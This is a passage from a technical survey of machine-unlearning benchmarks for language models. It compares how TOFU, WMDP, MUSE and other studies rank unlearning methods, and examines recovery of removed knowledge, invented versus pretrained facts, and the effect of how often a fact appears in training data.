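The agreement disappears because GA+KL destroyed the TOFU model. The model scored zero on the knowledge it was meant to keep, and a model that badly damaged also scores very well on forgetting. On WMDP, the same method left the model usable, and its MMLU score fell from 58.6% to 54.2%.

With only five methods, a rank correlation is significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test only if the two benchmarks put the methods in exactly the same order or exactly the reverse. Five methods can be ordered in 120 ways, so if the benchmarks were unrelated, the chance of one of those two results would be 2 in 120, or 1.7%. If the orders differ only by a swap of two neighbouring methods, $\rho = 0.9$, and the chance of a coefficient at least that far from zero in either direction is 10 in 120, or 8.3%. The coefficient is 0.9 when the task is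 to remove two authors instead of 20, because GA+KL and NPO+KL trade places.

HGU ranks first on both benchmarks, which is not very surprising in its authors' own paper, and this adds to the agreement between the two rankings. Without HGU, there are four methods and 24 possible orders. Even perfect agreement would then not be significant at the 5% level, because a perfect match or a perfect reversal would arise by chance 8.3% of the time. A comparison of ten methods would be much more useful, since a rank correlation of about 0.65 would be significant.

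Rankings also vary within TOFU. Across all eleven methods in the TOFU table, the rankings for removing two invented authors and for removing ten have a correlation coefficient of only 0.30. One method, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" while keeping its error low on the retain set, falls from second place to last. A mismatch between TOFU and WMDP rankings may therefore have nothing to do with hazardous knowledge.

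### Different metrics and base models

The worked example also uses different base models for its TOFU and WMDP columns, a Llama-family model for TOFU and Zephyr-7B for WMDP. This is common because each benchmark has its own customary models and scoring methods.

Common software could reduce this problem. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines nine unlearning methods and 16 evaluation metrics in one framework that supports TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. But it ranks eight methods on TOFU alone, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. It gives each method 27 tuning trials and combines ten metrics into scores for forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The privacy score is high when tests for traces of the removed data give similar results on the unlearned model and on a model not trained on that data.

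When Dorna and colleagues ranked the methods on all three scores, including privacy, SimNPO came first at 0.53, RMU second at 0.52 and gradient difference last at 0.009. Without privacy, gradient difference came first at 0.87, RMU fifth and SimNPO sixth. Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is about $-0.6$, even though both use the same unlearned models and the same stand-in. Gradient difference had removed so much that the model no longer behaved like one never trained on the invented authors.

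TOFU's full ranking includes a privacy score and WMDP's does not, so the two rankings reflect different goals. Leaving out privacy makes the goals more similar, but it also changes which method ranks first on TOFU.

RMU's side effects also differed between the benchmarks. It had the lowest usefulness score of the eight methods on TOFU, 0.61, but Li and colleagues found that it mostly preserved general ability on WMDP. This may be because the fictional authors to be forgotten in TOFU closely resemble those to be kept, or because the TOFU model was much smaller.

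Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on the facts that TOFU asks a model to forget and 30 without them, then measured how well 12 metrics distinguished the two groups. In 95% of pairs with one model from each group, the truth ratio was higher for the model trained on the facts. ROUGE, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, was higher for that model in 79% of pairs. Two benchmarks could therefore rank methods differently just because one uses a less accurate metric. The filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues would allow a similar test of multiple-choice accuracy, the metric WMDP uses.

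Most tests take only the model's single most probable answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead ask the same question several times with some randomness and look at the most revealing answer. If $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well answer $j$ matches the truth, their measure is

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right],$$

the average of the highest score among $k$ answers. They applied it to several methods on TOFU, the news half of MUSE, and WMDP, and found that leakage rose sharply with $k$ in almost every setting. This is evidence that a failure seen on harmless material also occurs on hazardous material, even if the scores differ. Some rise is built into the measure, because the highest score can't go down when more answers are added.

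One MUSE example shows why a comparison model is important. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant text as their most probable answer, but each produced 669 in at least one of 64 samples. A model retrained without the forget set also produced it. A correct answer among many samples can therefore be a lucky guess, and WMDP has no retrained model for measuring how often that happens.

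Reisizadeh and colleagues also report that the methods keep almost the same order when the number of samples or the amount of randomness changes. This supports the rankings within a benchmark, but it does not compare the order on TOFU with the order on WMDP. That comparison would be difficult because the two benchmarks are scored differently. When another language model judges the answers, it scores them 0 or 1 on TOFU and 1 to 3 on WMDP, where the researchers also use multiple-choice accuracy.

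In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) searched for better loss functions, the formulas that unlearning tries to minimize, and report that the best ones differed substantially across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. A small language model invented the formulas. Their program trained a model with each one, scored the result half on forgetting and half on usefulness, and had the language model modify the best formulas. They think a good formula depends on how much the forget and retain sets overlap and on whether the target is isolated facts, a style or long passages.

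Their finding is weaker evidence against transfer than it may seem. The base model and metrics differed between the benchmarks, and two searches on the same benchmark might also produce different formulas. Batorski and Swoboda found that even randomly generated, unrefined formulas could compete with established methods such as NPO. Many formulas may therefore work about equally well, so winning on a benchmark is little evidence that a formula is much better than the others. A more direct test would be to run the best formula from TOFU unchanged on WMDP and compare it with the formula found there.

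### Tuning and shared settings

Unlearning methods have adjustable settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Authors know their own method best and may tune it more carefully than its rivals. If they do this on every benchmark, their method can come first on all of them, and the rankings will seem to agree. Zhang and colleagues partly guard against this by reporting eight tuning trials for HGU and 10 to 12 for the main rival methods, but these counts don't show how well they chose the range of settings to try.

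Giving every method the same settings can also mislead, even though it looks fairer. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced GEMMU, an unlearning benchmark for models that take both images and text. GEMMU covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and tests each model on images and wordings not used in unlearning. It contains no hazardous knowledge, but the methods it tests include RMU and KL Min (essentially the method called GA+KL above).

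Chew and colleagues ran RMU and KL Min on LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same learning rates. They scored each method by the model's accuracy on what it should keep minus its accuracy on what it should forget. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL Min won by a wide margin, although the model and the knowledge were the same. If one paper had used the lower rate on a hazardous benchmark and another the higher rate on a harmless one, readers could easily have mistaken the reversal for a difference between the two kinds of knowledge.

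No single learning rate would have suited all nine methods in the study. On LLaVA, the best rate was $10^{-6}$ for plain gradient ascent and 200 times higher for training the model to say that it doesn't know. Yet five of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed used the same setting for every method.

They then tuned each method's settings separately, using only the training examples. Gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B. MANU, a newer method that had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark, came sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen3-VL-8B. The earlier benchmark used invented people whom the model learned about in fine-tuning, so tuning the settings may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

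Changing the base model also affected the results after this tuning. Across the nine methods, the Spearman correlation between the rankings on LLaVA and Qwen is 0.75, which is statistically significant but far from perfect. KL Min ranked third and RMU fifth on LLaVA, but on Qwen RMU ranked fourth and KL Min seventh. Which of the two did better depended on the base model even when the benchmark was the same, and most comparisons of TOFU with WMDP change both the model and the benchmark.

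## Experiments comparing invented facts with facts learned in pretraining

Comparisons of TOFU with WMDP usually change the model, the scoring and the subject at once, so they can't show why the results differ. One possible reason is that a model learns about TOFU's invented authors in fine-tuning and about hazardous biology in pretraining. Several teams have tested this by applying the same unlearning methods to invented facts and real ones.

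### Why the two may differ

Fine-tuning on invented facts makes a small, recent change to a finished model. The new facts may be only loosely connected to what the model already knew, so an unlearning method may only need to undo the fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues note that many unlearning methods are a kind of "reverse fine-tuning", which suits facts learned in fine-tuning.

Facts learned in pretraining were not added in a final training step that unlearning could undo. A model reads about a famous person in many documents that also mention other people, places and events. *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira et al., 2025) suggests that the model learns these relationships together, which makes it hard to remove only what it knows about one person. An invented novelist has few connections to anything outside the fine-tuning data.

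*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a small experiment comparing the two kinds of memory inside a model. The experimenters trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognize text that Pythia-70M had memorized in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the same model until it had memorized a secret string. The probe scored 0.500 on the string at six of the seven depths tested and 0.521 at the other, almost no better than chance. Pythia-70M is about a hundredth of the size of the models in most unlearning tests, and the two kinds of memory may look more alike in a larger model.

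Invented facts may also be easy to remove because training a model on anything new tends to make it lose some of what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Ren and colleagues warn that this can be mistaken for unlearning when the target facts came from fine-tuning. To measure the effect, an experimenter could train a second copy of the model on unrelated text for the same number of steps and count how many of the invented facts it loses.

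### Whether the knowledge comes back

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) compared four sets of facts, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Three sets contain facts the model learned in pretraining: the dates of major twentieth-century events, school and professional subjects from MMLU, and WMDP's questions on biology and cybersecurity. They cut the WMDP questions from 3,260 to 785, dropping near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, so that knowing one answer would not reveal another. The fourth set contains invented facts, randomly generated names paired with random birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning.

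The experiments used gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The main results include only runs in which accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

Deeb and Roger wanted to know whether these methods remove facts or hide them, and they define removal strictly. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights after training, $Y$ the correct answer to a question, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after the unlearning method $U$. The method has fully removed the answer only if

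$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Had the correct year been 1949, the weights after unlearning should show no predictable difference.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used a recovery check. They trained the model further after unlearning, then tested it on questions whose answers were not in that training. For the three sets of pretrained facts, at least 88% of the accuracy returned after every unlearning method. For the invented birthdays, less than 35% returned after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but much more returned after RMU.

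These percentages divide the unlearned model's accuracy by the original model's accuracy after the same further training, and both include lucky guesses. If the original model knew all of the birthdays, and guessing alone scores 25%, a recovery rate of 35% would restore only

$$\frac{0.35 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.13$$

of the accuracy above chance. On a pretrained set where the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would restore about 79% of it. Allowing for guesses therefore makes the contrast sharper.

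On the pretrained facts, including the WMDP questions, gradient difference and RMU both mostly hid knowledge rather than removing it. Tests on the birthdays alone would have predicted this for RMU but not for gradient difference, which appeared to remove the birthdays. RMU may have given similar results on both kinds of fact because it disturbs the model's processing of a subject and leaves the stored facts largely in place, wherever they came from.

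The limit on damage to retained knowledge does not explain the high recovery for real facts. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU strongly enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, accuracy on the historical dates was still high after the recovery check.

They also tested whether their recovery check could find birthdays that were still in the model. They fine-tuned only the first half of the model's layers on the birthdays, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the stored information stayed untouched. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35%, and the recovery check raised it back to 83%. The check can therefore recover facts learned in fine-tuning, which makes it more likely that gradient difference had erased the birthdays in the main experiment.

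But the birthday result was sensitive to a small error in the data. In an earlier version of the paper, the birthdays could be recovered after unlearning. The data for that version accidentally repeated a few names with different birth years. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to notice the duplicates and replace them, and the finding reversed. They do not explain why a few names mattered so much. The birthdays were their only set of fine-tuned facts, and they leave it to later work to test whether others behave the same way.

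### What else the model loses

A method can also succeed on the forget set but ruin the model. Kawakami and colleagues measured this damage for both invented and pretrained knowledge in LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a model that takes images and text. They taught it about 100 invented people and then tried to remove its knowledge of 50 of them. For pretrained knowledge, they picked 45 celebrities about whom the model already answered well and tried to remove its knowledge of 20. They used ten questions per person, half of them accompanied by a picture of the person's face. They tested gradient ascent, its penalized version GA+KL, and NPO.

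Accuracy on the people to forget fell for both invented people and celebrities. General ability, which the team measured with a test of skills such as recognizing objects and reading charts, fell by at most about 10% when the targets were invented people and by over 90% when they were celebrities. The low accuracy on celebrities hardly counts as successful unlearning, because the model lost most of its general ability too.

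The kind of knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the size of the gap. The difference in the number of people removed doesn't explain it either, because the team removed more invented people than celebrities, which should have done more damage in the invented case. The way they updated the model might explain part of the gap. For the invented people, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The team doesn't report using LoRA for the celebrities. If they changed all of the model's weights in that case, that could have caused some of the extra damage.

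This sort of choice made a large difference in another of their tests. The model scored 75.1 on the general test before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 71.1 when it updated both the language model and the component linking it to the image encoder, and to 48.8 when it updated only the language model.

Removing invented people can also severely damage a model. When Kawakami and colleagues removed the same number of invented people in five rounds of ten instead of all at once, the model had lost almost all its general ability by the end. A developer who saw only the single-round result would have badly underestimated the damage from repeated removal requests, even for invented facts.

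Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Entity-level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined which knowledge unlearning damages. They compared 20 of TOFU's invented authors with 20 real celebrities on the text model Llama2-7B, removing one person at a time and using 20 questions for each. To make sure the model knew the celebrities, they kept only questions about them that it had answered correctly.

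When the targets were celebrities, knowledge of other people and more distant knowledge changed in similar ways under all five methods. When the targets were invented authors, three of the methods damaged knowledge of the other invented authors most. In a related test, Ma and colleagues trained the chat version of the model to refuse questions about one invented author. Word overlap with the correct answers about other invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.08. It fell from 0.93 to 0.78 for real authors and did not fall for world facts.

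These experiments suggest that fine-tuned knowledge is more fragile than knowledge learned in pretraining. If so, TOFU, which fine-tunes a model on facts about invented authors, has two opposite biases. The target facts are too easy to remove, which makes unlearning methods look better than they are. The neighbouring facts are too easy to damage, which makes the methods look worse, because the model learned both in the same short fine-tuning run. A method that damages facts about the other invented authors might do less damage to the neighbours of a pretrained fact. Failure on a stand-in is usually safer to generalize from than success, but damage to neighbouring facts is a partial exception.

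### How quickly the knowledge goes

Chew and colleagues matched the two kinds of knowledge more closely than the earlier studies did. Their benchmark, GEMMU, pairs real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, such as an Opal Tower in Sydney. Each invented set contains 40 people or places. The team taught the invented facts by fine-tuning, then applied NPO to both members of each pair with the same settings, using LoRA throughout.

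Knowledge added by fine-tuning collapsed within the first epoch (one pass through the training examples), while knowledge of the real faces and landmarks declined much more slowly. The pattern was the same on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

The contrast was smaller when the researchers averaged over eight methods. They explain that some methods barely forget anything and others destroy the model, and in either case the kind of knowledge makes little difference. NPO, which gave the clearest result, came last of nine methods on both models in the team's main ranking, which covers only real concepts. The slow forgetting of real faces may therefore partly reflect how poorly NPO works on them. A different learning rate can also reverse which of two methods looks better, so a comparison at one shared setting can't show how large the difference in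 speed is.

Chew and colleagues warn that adapter-based fine-tuning such as LoRA may behave differently from training the whole model. LoRA confines the invented facts to a small set of added weights, and unlearning then uses the same kind of small update, which could make those facts unusually easy to remove.

The speed of forgetting matters less to a developer than the loss of knowledge the model should keep, since slow forgetting may just need more training. Stronger methods did work on the real concepts in GEMMU. On LLaVA, gradient difference cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images from 74.9% to 4.3% for the concepts to forget, and from 72.3% to 48.5% for the concepts to keep. Chew and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when removing pretrained knowledge.

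### A proposition about the cost of forgetting

Their Proposition 1 compares the least that a developer must give up in each case. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the pretrained model and $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning. The score $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ measures how well a model with weights $\theta$ knows the material to remove, and $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta)$ measures how well it knows other concepts. Either could be the average log-probability of the correct answers. Forgetting succeeds if $s_{\text{target}}(\theta_u)$ is no higher than a chosen threshold $\tau$. The retention cost is

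$$C = s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u).$$

For fine-tuned knowledge, the proposition states that a model can forget the facts without losing anything the original model $\theta_0$ had. Fine-tuning adds a change $\Delta_{\text{ft}}$ to the weights, giving $\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{ft}}$. The model did not know the facts before fine-tuning, so $s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) \le \tau$ and $\theta_0$ passes the forgetting test. Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{ft}}$ restores $\theta_0$, so nothing it had is lost.

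For pretrained knowledge, $\theta_0$ already contains the target. Let $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$, a positive number, be the drop in score that successful forgetting requires. The proposition then states that

$$C \ge \frac{\gamma\,(\mu\gamma - 2K\varepsilon_0)}{2K^2} > 0.$$

The constants $K$, $\varepsilon_0$ and $\mu$ come from three assumptions about a region $\Theta$ of possible weights around $\theta_0$. The change in weights is $\delta = \theta_u - \theta_0$, and its length is $\|\delta\|$.

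- **A1.** The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the weights, with $K > 0$.
- **A2.** Let $g$ be the slope (gradient) of the held-out score at the starting point $\theta_0$. Its length $\|g\|$ is at most $\varepsilon_0$. A small $\varepsilon_0$ means that the model is already close to its best on the concepts to keep.
- **A3.** For some $\mu > 0$, every change $\delta$ within the region satisfies

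$$C \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2 - g\cdot\delta.$$

The product $g\cdot\delta$ is the gain or loss that the starting slope alone would predict. The other term is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance moved.

A1 implies that lowering the target score by $\gamma$ requires a movement of at least $\gamma/K$. A2 and A3 imply that a movement of length $\|\delta\|$ carries a net penalty of at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2 - \varepsilon_0\|\delta\|$. Chew and colleagues require $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$ so that the penalty outweighs any possible gain at distance $\gamma/K$ and beyond. Substituting this minimum distance gives the bound.

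With the made-up values $\mu = 1$, $K = 2$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, forgetting by $\gamma = 0.6$ causes damage of at least 0.03, and forgetting by $\gamma = 1.2$ causes damage of at least 0.15. Doubling the required forgetting multiplies the minimum damage by five. Chew and colleagues do not estimate the constants for a real model, so the proposition cannot be compared numerically with their experiments.

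The claim about fine-tuned knowledge is true, because a developer who kept the earlier model can restore it. But the claim measures loss only against what that earlier model knew. In TOFU, the model must also retain what it learned about the other invented authors in the same fine-tuning run, and restoring the earlier model would erase that too. A solution with no loss by the claim's measure would therefore fail TOFU's test. The claim also doesn't imply that a method without access to the earlier weights will recover them.

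The claim about pretrained knowledge depends heavily on A3, which Chew and colleagues call "a strong assumption". Under A3, every weight change within the region brings the penalty, whatever its direction. But a network with billions of weights can probably be changed in many directions that hardly affect a given set of concepts. Some changes have no effect at all. In a transformer's attention layers, for example, slightly enlarging one weight matrix and shrinking the next by the same factor leaves every output the same. If the held-out score has zero slope at $\theta_0$, A3 wrongly predicts a loss from that change.

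The bound is also local, so it doesn't cover weights far from $\theta_0$, such as those of a model retrained without the relevant documents. Such a model might lack the target knowledge and keep nearly everything else.

The proof never uses the fact that the model learned the target in pretraining. Chew and colleagues use assumption A3 to express the idea that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other knowledge. If the same three assumptions held around a fine-tuned model, the same steps would prove that removing invented facts also does damage, measured against that model. The proposition shows what would follow from entanglement, but experiments are needed to show whether pretrained facts are more entangled than invented ones.

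### The case for invented facts

Invented facts still give experimenters an exact reference model at little cost, which real facts rarely do.

Invented facts also make guessing easier to rule out, so a high score after unlearning is much clearer evidence that the knowledge survived. After the same further training, a model that had never learned Deeb and Roger's random birthdays scored at most 31.2%, close to chance. A model that has lost the date of a real event might still work out the decade from other history it knows.

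These advantages don't depend on fine-tuning. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) put synthetic biographies into the pretraining data and trained a twin model on the same data without them. Each biography gives nine attributes, such as a name, nationality and birthday. The largest two models each have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The twin serves as a reference, as in TOFU, but here the other model learned the invented facts during pretraining.

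Wei and colleagues tried to remove half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times and keep the other half. They tested RMU, the newer SatImp and a circuit-breaking method. An ideal result would match the twin on the removed biographies and the original model on everything else. None of the methods achieved this, although SatImp came closest, and all three damaged the biographies that the model was supposed to keep. The general pattern was the same when the team used those biographies as the retain set instead of Wikipedia text.

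This resembles the failure on TOFU, where removing facts about some invented authors also damages the model's knowledge of the others. Fine-tuning may therefore not be the only cause of that damage, though Ma and colleagues' comparison might suggest it is. Very similar biographies may be hard to separate whether the model learned them in pretraining or in fine-tuning. The many repetitions may also matter, since how often a fact appears can affect how hard it is to remove.

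Wei and colleagues' models could also support a better-controlled experiment than any of those above. Researchers could fine-tune the twin on the same biographies, then apply the same unlearning methods to both models. Only the stage of training at which the models learned the facts would differ. In the existing comparisons, the invented and real facts also differ in how much they connect to other knowledge and how often the model has seen them.

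Another option is to use real facts with relatively few connections to other knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces a set of questions on five historical topics, including the Cod Wars, the Battle of Talas and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Models learned about these topics in pretraining, but the topics are less widely connected than Harry Potter. Using them avoids the artificial final training run needed to teach a model invented facts, but leaves researchers without an exact reference model.

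*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports a method that worked on Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, both for concepts learned in pretraining and for 20 invented TOFU authors learned in fine-tuning. However, the measure was accuracy, and Deeb and Roger's methods also lowered accuracy on facts that the models later recovered.

Many researchers work with fine-tuned facts because pretraining experiments are expensive. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) uses only fine-tuned models to study how the form of the training data affects later unlearning. Its authors believe their findings may extend to pretraining but lacked the computing resources to test this.

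None of these experiments compares invented facts with dangerous knowledge. Deeb and Roger's WMDP questions come closest, but they are themselves a screened stand-in. In the recovery check, they behaved like the historical dates and school subjects, and unlike the invented birthdays after gradient difference. Ordinary facts from pretraining therefore look like a better stand-in than invented ones for predicting whether removed knowledge will return, even when they have nothing to do with weapons.

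## Experiments on how often a fact appears in the training data

Real and invented facts differ in how often they appear in the training data, as well as in when the model learned them. A famous actor may appear in hundreds of thousands of documents, and a particular laboratory finding in two or three. If frequency affects how hard a fact is to remove, results on a stand-in could be misleading just because it is much more or less common than the dangerous knowledge.

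### Fake biographies at two frequencies

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) controlled frequency exactly by training small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people. They generated 10,000 biographies, each giving a person's birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and 60,000 questions about these details. Half of the people formed the retain set. The other half was split about equally into a high-count group, a low-count group and a group for measuring collateral damage. High-count people had ten times as many biographies in the training data as anyone else. The four models used the GPT-2 design and had 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters.

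The training data included everyone's biographies but questions only about people in the retain set. Before unlearning, the models scored about 80% on questions about both high-count and low-count people.

Krishnan and colleagues then applied unlearning to the questions about one group, without using the biographies. They tested the model by asking the questions and by giving it the start of a biography to complete. When they used gradient ascent to remove employers from the 20-million-parameter model, scores on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups. But the biography score ended about 20 percentage points higher for high-count people than for low-count people, so the model had kept more of the facts it had seen often.

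High-count facts were harder to remove at all four model sizes, and also with SimNPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent. The exception was training the models to answer "I don't know", which left biography scores at 98% or above for both high-count and low-count facts. This method therefore hid the facts regardless of frequency. With gradient ascent and SimNPO, larger models lost the answers to the questions but kept more of the biographies than smaller models did. Results on small models may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on large ones.

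Each repeat of a high-count biography used new wording for the same facts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of varied wording. This matters little for forecasting, because common facts in real training data also appear in many wordings. A bigger limitation is that training made 100 passes over the data, so the models trained on even a low-count biography at least 100 times.

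### Real facts in OLMo's training data

For a more realistic test, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an open language model whose main training data, Dolma, is publicly searchable. They chose sets of questions about capital cities, book authors and assorted facts from Wikipedia. For each question, they counted how often the subject and the answer occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma. They sorted each set into three equal groups by count, then applied unlearning to up to 100 facts from either the low-count or the high-count group, using the middle group as the retain set.

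| Questions | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

For the same loss of general ability, OLMo's answers usually worsened less on high-count facts than on low-count facts. Krishnan and colleagues show the size of this difference mainly as curves. In the captions, they report a difference in both forgetting scores for capitals and Wikipedia facts, but in only one score or neither for books. Books also have the smallest ratio of high to low counts, which fits with frequency being the cause.

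The counts only roughly measure how often the model read a fact. The low-count group includes the question of who wrote "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", with a count of 128, because few documents use the play's full title. OLMo must have read many times that Shakespeare wrote *Othello*. Errors like this put some well-known facts in the low-count group and probably make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Still, *LMEnt* (2025) found that counts of subject and answer together match what a model knows more closely than the subject's Wikipedia page views do.

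### When two scores disagree

One forgetting score measures the answers OLMo writes. For the other, Krishnan and colleagues show the model a question with its answer and compare the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". In some cases the written answers about facts that appear often in the training data got worse, but the true-or-false score never fell below 99%. The model could apparently still recognize facts it no longer produced.

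In this true-or-false test, as Krishnan and colleagues describe it, all of the question-answer pairs from the forget set are correct, so a model biased toward answering "True" would score well even if it didn't know the facts. Scores for low-count facts did fall, so this bias can't explain all of the results, but adding some false pairs would have made them clearer.

The two kinds of measurement also gave different results for collateral damage. OLMo's written answers to ordinary questions got worse, but its scores did not drop on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage. Both tests compare the probabilities of fixed options. Studies of WMDP usually rely on MMLU to show that a model has kept its general ability, so they may miss this kind of damage.

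The same gap could distort comparisons between WMDP accuracy and TOFU scores based on written answers. A method that mainly stops a model from producing answers could look better on TOFU than on WMDP even if it removed equally little of the knowledge that each benchmark tests.

### What frequency leaves unexplained

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) also trained models from scratch, using an artificial language in which every word has a single role. Their basic data set gives 120,000 subjects six attributes each, and they trained a 31-million-parameter model on each fact 460 times. They cite the finding about frequency but do not test it, since all of their facts appear equally often.

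Iofinova and Alistarh's results agree with Krishnan and colleagues' that a model can lose a fact in one form and keep it in another. In one version of the data, a subject's first attribute determines the second, and knowing either is enough to work out the other. Iofinova and Alistarh made the model "forget" the first attribute by training it to give the same value for every subject. When they updated all the weights, the model forgot the first attribute but kept the second almost entirely. When they updated only some layers, the model either lost most of its knowledge of the second attribute or kept nearly all of it, depending on which layers they changed.

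Frequency was constant in these experiments, so it can't account for such large differences. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Chen and Amiri, 2026) similarly argues that researchers have looked for the causes of difficulty mostly in the data. It instead predicts difficulty from a model's circuits, the connected internal components that produce an answer. Two equally common facts may therefore differ in how hard they are to remove.

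### Claims from scientific papers

Hazardous biology is more like the contents of research papers than a list of capital cities. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tried to make language models unlearn claims from papers in Dolma in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026). They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims and used only one set for unlearning. If a method removes the claim itself, scores should fall on both sets.

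Scores fell mostly on the set used for unlearning. For claims from medical papers, unlearning with gradient difference cut a newer OLMo model's share of exactly correct answers from 78.6% to 35.8% on that set, but only from 66.0% to 61.1% on the other set.

The forgetting did spread to the second set for some papers. Computer science papers forgotten on both sets tended to have fewer citations than those forgotten only on the set used for unlearning. This held in most of the six combinations of method and question set. Paul and colleagues suggest that a highly cited claim is harder to remove because a model learns it from many later papers as well as from the original.

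This is the closest available parallel to specialist hazardous knowledge, and its results are in the same direction as the OLMo results, but the evidence is weaker. Citations are an indirect measure of frequency, each comparison covers only 53 to 70 papers, and the team reports no significance test. The papers with the most errors also had unusually many questions, which gave them more chances to show an error on both sets.

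### Niche historical events as a middle case

*Unlearning That Lasts* includes a stand-in dataset of historical questions, Less Prominent Facts, whose topics fall between invented authors and world-famous subjects in how well known they are. The topics include the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials and the eruption of Krakatoa. The dataset has 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain about related events, such as the Moon landing for Challenger and the destruction of Pompeii for Krakatoa.

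The dataset's creators wanted to avoid the extra fine-tuning that invented authors require. They also wanted a more realistic target than Harry Potter, which they consider too widely known to represent what people would ask a developer to remove. They object to the many yes-or-no questions in TOFU because a model that guesses will be right half the time, and more often if it gets several attempts at reworded versions. Their own questions ask for specific names, dates and places, which are hard to guess.

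To check that the facts are less prominent, they measured how much probability Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gives to each token of the correct answers. The average log-probability was $-1.78$, compared with $-0.52$ for questions about four celebrities. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probabilities are

$$e^{-1.78} \approx 0.17 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-0.52} \approx 0.59.$$

The model gives the niche facts lower probabilities, which the team takes as a sign that they were rarer in its training data. But the team did not count how often the facts appeared there, and an unusual place name can get a low probability because of its spelling.

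The paper tests several methods on both the niche events and the celebrities. The table shows the percentage of questions that a model still answered correctly for at least one of several wordings. JensUn, the paper's own method, trains the model to answer "No idea".

| Method | Niche events (%) | Celebrities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0 | 22.1 |
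| NPO | 6.0 | 50.4 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 42.7 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 6.1 |

All four methods left more knowledge of the celebrities than of the niche events, as one would expect if prominent facts are harder to remove. But the two columns come from different models, and the training differed too. The models trained on reworded test questions for the niche events but on paragraphs of text for the celebrities, so the forgetting had to generalize further from the training text to the test questions. This could explain much of the gap.

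The low scores for niche events also did not always last. A recovery check using unrelated text raised the score from 2% to 51% after gradient difference, but only from 12% to 14% after RMU. Fairly obscure real facts can therefore return after gradient difference, unlike the invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger removed with the same method.

### Where hazardous knowledge falls

There seems to be no published count of hazardous or dual-use biology text in open training data. The closest is a count of chemical terms in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), which describes a search index for more than half of the training data of Apertus, an open Swiss language model. About 2.96 million English documents in the index contain at least one of 17 terms from a list of dangerous substances and their ingredients. The highest counts are for common chemicals,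 which most documents mention for reasons unrelated to weapons, so the total is a poor measure of how often the model was trained on hazardous text.

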